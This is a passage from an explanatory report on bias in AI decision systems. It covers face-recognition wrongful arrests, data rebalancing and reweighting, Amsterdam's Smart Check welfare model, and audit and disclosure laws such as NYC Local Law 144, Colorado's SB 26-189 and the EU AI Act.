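The grandmother lost her home because she could not pay her bills while in jail. Her case shows that a false match can also harm someone from a group for which the software usually makes fewer errors.

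In each case, the software returned the wrong person as a possible match and the police failed to rule that person out. More accurate software would produce fewer wrong matches, but no software could reliably identify the man in Gatlin's picture. The police could have checked whether the suspect was pregnant, or whether the accused had ever visited the state, without better technology.

Nine cases are too few to show how much of the racial pattern comes from the software. Police may search for Black suspects more often, and Black people may be more likely to appear in police photo collections. Officers may also be less willing to believe a Black suspect's alibi. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how many searches police ran for each group, how many returned the wrong person, and what officers did next.

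People can also make a weak match look like strong evidence. In some cases, police have made suggestive remarks that encouraged a witness to confirm the software's match. FAS warns that adding a human reviewer is not enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on faces that people also find hard.

Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, used facial recognition to identify him as a cheque fraud suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, who denies wrongdoing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case in November 2026. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

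Meredith also found good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling does not settle whether the detective is liable, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow it. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department's policy already prohibited officers from identifying a suspect by facial recognition alone.

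## Diversifying and rebalancing data as a remedy

When a system serves one group badly, the usual advice is to make its training data more diverse. If a face-matching network mixes up Black women's faces, developers could add photographs of Black women, give the existing ones more weight in training, or generate artificial ones. Such changes have often narrowed the gaps between groups in tests. But when Amsterdam tried a rebalanced welfare-fraud model on real applicants, the model seemed to be biased against different groups than before.

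### What each technique changes

Collecting more examples from a group addresses underrepresentation directly, because it gives the model new information, such as how eczema looks on dark skin. But it is slow and expensive, and it does not help if the new labels contain the same errors as the old ones.

Resampling rebalances the data developers already have. Suppose a hospital has 900 X-rays of men and 100 of women. It can oversample the women by using each of their X-rays nine times, or undersample the men by discarding 800 of theirs. Either way, both sexes then have equal influence on training, so it no longer favours a rule that works mainly for men. But copies add no information, and a large network may memorise the 100 images. Undersampling discards information about men, some of which would also have helped the model read women's X-rays.

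Reweighting has much the same effect without copying or discarding examples. Training multiplies each example's error by a weight, so a weight of nine works like nine copies. Developers can also choose weights that make an outcome equally common in every group, as in the study of college students. Each combination of group and outcome then gets a weight equal to the number of examples expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In this invented example, a city has records of 1,000 welfare investigations, half of which found a problem.

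| Nationality and result | Records | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, no problem | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

In the original records, investigators found problems with 40% of the Western applicants and 65% of the non-Western ones. After weighting, the figure is 50% for both. This is a sensible correction if investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants. If the difference is real, the reweighted model will overestimate the risk for Western applicants and underestimate it for non-Western ones.

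Developers create synthetic examples by training a generative model on real images and then using it to produce new ones, such as X-rays of women with a rare disease. This is most useful when real patients are hard to find. But a model trained on images of only a few women may produce images with too little variety.

When rebalancing is not enough, developers can change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding to it 0.05 times the largest gap in true positive rates between groups. Of the two rules from the start of this account, one makes 25 errors in 1,000, all in a group of 50, and the other makes 30, all in a group of 950. With a similar penalty on the gap in error rates, the first rule scores 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the second scores 0.03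 + 0.05 × 0.03 ≈ 0.032. The second rule now has the lower score, so training selects it even though it makes more errors.

Developers can also set a different threshold for each group without changing the model. This worked in the employer's test, but it requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. It also cannot help when a model does no better than guessing, as with DeepDerm on dark skin.

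*Bias Mitigation in Big Data Systems* (Assumang, Eleweke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found no technique that was best in every case. Rebalancing the data suited cases where some groups were underrepresented, and changing the training objective gave more control to developers who could retrain the model. For software bought from a vendor, adjusting thresholds was the most practical option.

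### Balanced collections of faces

Bahiru and colleagues combined photographs from several public collections into BalancedFace, a dataset meant to contain equal shares of 189 combinations of age, race and sex. They trained the same network on BalancedFace and on two older collections, UTKFace and FairFace, to guess a person's sex. The table shows the share of each group whose sex the network guessed correctly.

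| Group | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| East Asian women | 88.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| White men | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| East Asian men | 70.1% | 68.2% | 74.1% |

Among women, the accuracy gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest accuracy fell from 19.5 percentage points with FairFace to 8.9 with BalancedFace. Accuracy rose most for Black women but fell for Black men. Average accuracy across Black women and men was 73.8% with UTKFace, 70.4% with FairFace and 72.8% with BalancedFace. Much of the gain for Black women therefore came from the network labelling Black faces "male" less often, rather than from better distinguishing Black women from Black men.

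Bahiru and colleagues also seem to have tested each network on images from its own collection, and they did not match the collections for size. Some of the differences between the networks may therefore come from harder photographs or a larger training set.

In *FairTalking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems when they tested software that detects deepfake videos of people talking. Every training set had 2,371 real and 2,372 fake videos, and only the mix of people differed. They tested all the detectors on the same balanced set. In the table, "fakes caught" is the share detected when the threshold allows false alarms on at most 0.1% of real videos. The other columns are indices of the differences between groups, where lower is fairer.

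| Detector | Training mix | Fakes caught | False positive disparity | Accuracy disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Imbalanced | 87.9% | 51.1 | 2.46 |
| Xception | Balanced | 98.5% | 41.1 | 2.47 |
| FTCN | Imbalanced | 29.4% | 77.2 | 3.05 |
| FTCN | Balanced | 37.0% | 63.6 | 3.39 |
| TALL | Imbalanced | 68.0% | 49.4 | 3.53 |
| TALL | Balanced | 90.0% | 27.3 | 1.24 |
| Adapter | Imbalanced | 79.9% | 29.8 | 1.78 |
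| Adapter | Balanced | 97.8% | 14.3 | 0.62 |

Balancing the data helped all four detectors catch more fakes and reduced the disparity in false positives, although the disparity in accuracy rose slightly for two of them. The size of these effects is uncertain because the test set contains only a tenth of the collection's 2,964 real videos, or about six for each of the 48 combinations of race, sex and age. A single false positive can therefore change a combination's false positive rate by about 16 percentage points.

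Training a model on equal numbers of people from each group may not make it equally accurate for all of them. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) trained face-recognition networks on photographs of 28,000 people, with equal numbers labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Accuracy was still lower for African faces (93.4%) than for Caucasian ones (96.7%).

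The researchers argue that people with the same label do not all contribute equally. They used a classifier to score how clearly each face belonged to its labelled group, then removed half the African group. Accuracy on African faces was 92.8% when they kept the highest-scoring people and 90.0% when they kept the lowest-scoring. The same choice made no difference for Asian faces.

They then tried to even out the scores by repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average. The table compares this with removing people at random. Both methods left 14,000 people.

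| Training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28,000 people | 96.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| 14,000, random removal | 93.8% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| 14,000, balanced by score | 92.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.0% | 91.8% |

At this size, balancing by score nearly closed the gap, partly by making the network less accurate on Caucasian faces. Accuracy was also lower for every group than with the full dataset. Removing only 3,500 people was a better compromise, since it narrowed the spread between groups and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. But the method removes people whom the classifier rated as untypical, perhaps including many of mixed heritage. If the network then recognises such people less well, the averages for the four labelled groups may not show it.

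### Synthetic medical images

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) generated synthetic chest X-rays, skin photographs and lymph node slides. They used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. They could specify each image's diagnosis and either its hospital or the patient's sex, which let them represent each hospital or sex equally without changing how common each disease was in the data. They then trained a diagnostic network on both the real and synthetic images.

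On X-rays from a collection the network had not trained on, average AUC improved by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. In one skin test, where the real training data contained at most 100 images of one sex, synthetic images improved detection of high-risk cancers by 27.3% on familiar kinds of photograph and 63.5% on unfamiliar ones. Balance may not explain all of this improvement, because the skin-image generator had also learned from unlabelled photographs of the populations in the unfamiliar tests.

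Adding synthetic images can help even when nobody controls whom they show. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* cites an earlier study that added ten synthetic X-rays for every real one, without specifying their content, and raised AUC by 2.8%. The newer work generates images of patients of a specified sex, age and race, and filters out those that do not match. Without this check, the generator could introduce new label errors.

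*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports that one network trained on synthetic images had an AUC gap of 0.014 by race, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for networks trained on real images. The evidence is weaker for age, where the gap was 0.017 with synthetic images and 0.011 to 0.036 with real ones, so at least one network trained on real images had a smaller gap.

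Ktena and colleagues do not present synthetic images as a replacement for representative data. A generator also learns from existing labels, so it can repeat doctors' mistakes in its new images.

### Neutralising race and sex inside a language model

An employer that uses a language model to screen résumés cannot rebalance the vast amount of text it learned from. Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes as it reads. Their method has four steps, which they apply at every layer of the model:

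1. They give the model invented cases that differ in race or sex, and average its activations for each group.
2. They subtract one group's average from the other's and rescale the result. This gives a direction, $u$, along which the groups differ.
3. They find the midpoint, $b$, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, they move each activation, $v$, to the midpoint:

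$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the average position is 4 for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates, so the midpoint is 3. A résumé at 4.5 and another at 1.8 would both move to 3, while everything unrelated to that direction would stay the same.

The method also worked when a résumé had no name but mentioned a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. However, it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Google's Gemma 3. A simpler method that removed the direction altogether severely damaged the Gemma 3 models. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women, so the method's effect on other groups is unknown.

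A model can make equal decisions about demographic groups and still represent them differently. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, but the internal signals that influence hiring did differ. These differences could start to affect decisions when an employer changes the instructions or adds details about the job.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

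In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so an unwarranted investigation can be distressing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It used 15 features, including assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The labels may have been unreliable because they depended partly on investigators' judgement.

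The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, obtained the model and persuaded the city to run further tests. Its figures for the original model show that the results depend heavily on the measure used.

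| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. In the dispute over COMPAS, different measures of fairness also gave conflicting results. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

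The city then reweighted the training data as in the earlier example. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap by nationality almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. But the city had not checked for bias against full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, and that gap (the last row of the table) grew substantially.

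*Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023 the city tested it on nearly 1,600 new applications. One employee checked each application the model flagged, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision.

The bias now appeared to have reversed. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. It led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. According to the city's more favourable summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

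The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If 7% of new applications deserved investigation and nothing else had changed, an application with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the new bias.

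Chance may explain part of the reversal. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. An unbiased model could easily produce that gap. The pilot's applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier test.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

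In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates called for an end to the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

### Consent, pay and privacy

A more diverse dataset requires more people's data, and developers have often taken photographs from the internet without asking. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 image datasets used to study fairness. Most contained images from the internet, and seven well-known datasets had been withdrawn by their creators.

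Xiang's team at Sony built an alternative called FHIBE, with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants agreed to specific uses of their images and can withdraw them at any time without losing their pay. When someone withdraws images, Sony tries to replace them with similar ones. The median payment to participants was 12 times the applicable minimum wage. The team also used AI to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, and checked every image by hand.

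FHIBE is a dataset for testing models, and it is far smaller than the datasets developers use to train face-recognition networks. About 45% of its images come from Africa, a region such datasets usually neglect. Even so, when the researchers divided people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, the median group had only nine images. Researchers can use FHIBE to find large gaps between broad groups, such as the lower performance its creators found for older people, but they can learn little from it about most narrow groups.

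Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* reports that some developers do not check for bias because they lack ethically sourced images. Others guess people's race or sex from photographs. Xiang and colleagues warn that wrong guesses can harm the people concerned and make the results unreliable.

### Recording group membership to find gaps

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, which call for more openness about the limitations and biases of health datasets. They also ask developers to investigate how bias could enter a system while they are building it. More than 350 people from 58 countries took part in four rounds of voting on the recommendations, according to *Data Fit for Health Equity*. Better documentation could warn a hospital that a skin-cancer dataset contains few people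 with dark skin, although it would not add the missing patients.

Developers can sometimes reduce a gap between groups without using group labels in training. López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, worked on software that activates a device when it detects a Spanish phrase. They altered the frequencies in the recordings so that the model would rely less on vocal features linked to sex, age or accent. They also trained a small model to imitate a larger one that had learned from 4.5 million hours of audio. One technique they tested reduced disparities by about 40% for sex and accent and 84% for age.

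But López and colleagues still needed to know the speakers' sex, age and accent to measure the improvement. Their test had only 47 speakers, none aged 20 or under, and it left out groups with fewer than 20 recordings. A shortage of data can therefore keep a group out of testing as well as training.

European Union data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin and health. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such information to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough, subject to safeguards. Amsterdam could not legally give journalists its applicants' records, so it ran their tests itself and returned only the totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports suggests that other public bodies could do the same. However, outsiders have to trust the results, and Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its own.

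### Using race or sex in the correction

Even when a developer can lawfully use data to find a gap, using the same data to close it may be harder. Since 1991, US employment law has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. That could rule out the separate cut-offs in the employer's test.

Collecting more examples from a neglected group carries less legal risk because it does not require treating applicants with the same score differently. Reweighting carries intermediate risk because the finished model applies one rule to everyone, but the developer has used race or sex to decide how much each person's record counts. The penalty on gaps between groups raises the same legal question, as it also uses group membership only during training.

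## Disclosure, audits and anti-discrimination rules

The other common remedy is transparency, which leaves the system unchanged but lets outsiders see what it does, in the hope that public pressure, lawsuits or competition will force a repair. A developer can describe the data and model, an institution can publish results by group or tell people that software was used in decisions about them, and either can let outsiders test the system. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish results by group for hiring software and notify applicants, but few employers appear to have done so.

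### Four kinds of transparency

Developers can describe their data and models in a standard form. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. It gives a dataset's purpose, the people it includes, the methods used to collect and label the records, and the uses to avoid. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that gives a trained model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups. Ceccon and colleagues say that most such documentation is descriptive, and propose adding measurements of underrepresentation, label bias and proxies.

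A datasheet for the hospital risk score would have listed the cost of care as the label, but a reader would still have had to realise that cost understates Black patients' needs. Although the use of cost was not secret, researchers found the bias only after they obtained the scores and the patients' medical records.

| Kind of transparency | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
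| Description of data and model | Which label Amazon's recruiting tool learned | How many women the tool marked down |
| Results by group | That DeepDerm found 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark | Whether skin colour, rare cancers or the photographs caused the gap |
| Notice to the person affected | That Wisconsin scored its students, and used race to do so | Whether other students with the same risk got different scores |
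| Access for outside testers | That Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score | Outcomes nobody recorded, such as how rejected applicants would have performed |

Outside access revealed the most in these cases, but what it reveals depends on what the testers receive. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York City's rules let the auditor decide how to examine the software and what evidence to collect. The rules also do not specify whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process around it.

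### What New York City's Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies, but not to the vendors that make the software.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. It does not have to offer them another way to apply.

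The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a worked example, part of which appears below.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Compared with | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
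| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | Men, 48% | 0.98 |
| Asian applicants | 616 | 302 | 49% | White applicants, 52% | 0.95 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 44% | White applicants, 52% | 0.84 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42% | White men, 52% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41% | White men, 52% | 0.79 |

Only the last group falls below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. The rule is unreliable for small groups because one selection can change the result. If the employer had selected one more Native American woman, that group's impact ratio would have been 0.90. With large groups, real differences can pass the rule. If an employer selected 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.84, which passes, even though a gap that size would almost never arise by chance.

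The auditor could also leave out the Native American women's ratio, because the rule allows this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the number of women in the group and their selection rate.

A low ratio has no consequences under Local Law 144 itself. In another example from the rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58. According to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require an employer to act on such a result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

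### How few employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

This does not show that the other employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, but only one might need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, and outsiders cannot check. The researchers call this "null compliance" because a missing audit might mean either that the employer is ignoring the law or that the law does not apply.

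Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. A published audit might provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more than the maximum fine, which the researchers calculate to be $547,500 a year.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

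In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

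The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### How a discriminatory tool can pass the audit

When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the employer's cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

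An audit can also combine data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different jobs. Suppose one employer selects 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. The other employers in the audit select 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The combined ratio is 0.95, and the first employer can post it as its own result because it contributed some data. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the result.

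Missing data can hide a disparity too. Many applicants do not give their race or sex, and the law forbids auditors to infer it. In the city's worked example, 250 such people are left out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much these people could matter. If $s$ is the number of people selected from a group, $a$ the number who applied, and $x$ the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

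$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

In the example, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 27% (170/640) or as high as 66% (420/640). If the white selection rate stays at 52%, the impact ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27, rather than the reported 0.84. These limits assume that all 250 people were Black, which is very unlikely. But if only 38 of them were Black, the same share as among the other applicants, and the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would still fall to 0.77.

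Several of the real audits lacked demographic data for more than half of their applicants. If applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, 28% of the impact ratios across the real audits were below 0.80. Under the extreme assumption about the missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below that level.

When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use "test data", for which the city sets no standards. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and such scores cannot be used to measure how the tool treats real people.

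The audits also cover only race and sex. A tool that rejected every applicant over 40 could pass, so an audit under this law would not address the age claim against Workday. An impact ratio also does not measure ability, so a tool could select equal shares of men and women while rejecting the most capable women.

Failing the four-fifths test is also weak evidence of bias. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. But each audit compares many groups, some of them tiny, so a fair tool could easily produce a low ratio by chance.

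### Laws in force and laws to come

Other governments have chosen different combinations of disclosure, testing and outright bans. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice | Enforced since July 2023 |
| US health-care rule under section 1557 | Health providers and insurers that receive federal money | No discrimination through decision tools; efforts to find and reduce the risk | Decision-tool duties took effect in May 2025 |
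| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | No discriminatory use of AI; notice to workers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers, among others | Disclosure of whether AI played a part in mass layoffs | First duties began on 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of decision software | Documentation, notice, explanation, human review | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
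| California privacy regulations | Larger businesses | Notice, access to information, opt-out or appeal | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly developers | Data quality and bias checks | Due to start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |

In Illinois, HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and add notice requirements (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban covers AI that has a discriminatory effect, and the law specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. But it does not require an audit, so an employer could break the law without knowing it.

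Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, requires employers to tell the public when AI contributed to layoffs (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). This disclosure does not show whether the employer's software chose fairly between workers.

The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing the faults in training data. It classifies many systems used in hiring, education, policing and the courts as high-risk. Their developers must use training and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. They must also look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, take steps to prevent them, and state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. Stating those assumptions could have exposed the hospital score's fault, because the developer would have had to explain why spending was a good measure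 of need.

These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Act requires developers to detect and reduce bias, but Ceccon and colleagues point out that it does not specify how. A developer could make the data representative by adding more people from a small group without noticing that those people's labels were wrong.

The US health-care rule applies to tools that support decisions about patients. Health providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. The hospital risk score did not use race, so a search for race alone would have missed it, but the rule would have covered it because it used age and sex. A separate 2024 regulation requires certified health-record software to give users information about predictive tools, similar to what a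 model card contains. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed dropping that requirement.

### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

Colorado passed the first broad US law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also included yearly impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the state's attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law drops these duties and relies mostly on disclosure.

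The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a developer to tell its customers which categories of data it used for training, as far as it knows, and the tool's known limitations. An employer, school, lender or other user must tell people that software will influence a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the user has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong information and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

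A rejected job applicant in Colorado could therefore learn that software had played a part in the decision, which tool it was, and what kinds of data it used. The applicant could correct a wrong employment date but not the score. The law does not require anyone to publish results by group, so the applicant could not find out whether the tool rejected older or Black people more often.

The human reviewer must have training, look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's output. These conditions address a weakness seen in the résumé experiment, where people tended to follow biased recommendations. But applicants get this review only if they are rejected and request it.

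*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's new regulations apply only when software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter to consider would usually fall under Colorado's law but not California's. When the California rules do apply, they generally let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

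Most of Colorado's law does not apply to hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Patients usually receive only a general notice that the organisation uses advanced technology. An organisation that uses covered software to decide who qualifies for financial help must also describe the software's role and the types of information it used, and tell patients how to ask for a correction or, where applicable, a human review. The law's list of covered decisions does not include policing or sentencing.

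Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and a court would divide liability between the developer and the user according to their fault. The disclosure law also voids contracts that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. This settles part of the question that the Workday judge had to decide by interpreting the word "agent", but only for claims under Colorado law.

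The start date is uncertain. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the case could delay the act's replacement. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still expected the duties to begin on 1 January.

### Federal opposition

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that impose this liability. The order does not change Title VII or stop private lawsuits, but it leaves people who suspect a biased tool with less help from the government. Five months after the order, the EEOC decided to close its disparate-impact investigations.

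A second executive order, in December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It cited Colorado's 2024 act as an example of a law that might force AI to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Colorado rewrote its act after months of legal and political pressure, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

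### Objections to the rules

Businesses object to the cost and the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks Colorado for at least a year between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replies that the promise is not binding. Crenshaw also complains that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance. Without an estimate, it is hard to judge whether the benefits justify the expense. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules.

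Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using automated tools because of Local Law 144. Whether this helped applicants depends on how the employers then chose people. Recruiters can be biased too, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

A weak audit may be worse than none if people trust it. Gerchick and colleagues describe one audit that used only test data and marked every result green for "clear". Another auditor said that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers recommend stricter requirements, including a central public archive, a standard format and tests for more groups. These would make bad audits easier to spot, but employers could still avoid the requirements if they still decided for themselves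 whether the law applied.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Colorado lets them withhold such information if they say they are doing so. Outsiders can still measure a program's error rates without seeing its code, as the National Physical Laboratory did with police face-matching software. It is harder to justify keeping the label or the results for each group secret, since disclosing them would help a great deal in judging whether the software is fair and do little to help anyone copy it.

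The federal government objects mainly that these rules push companies to equalise outcomes even when groups really differ. Local Law 144 does not require equal selection rates, and under Title VII an employer can defend a practice that is related to the job. But Wright and colleagues note that employers have a strong incentive to aim for an impact ratio of 0.80 to avoid scrutiny. The imaginary employer at the start could have reached a ratio of 1 by choosing low scorers at random, most of whom would have done badly.

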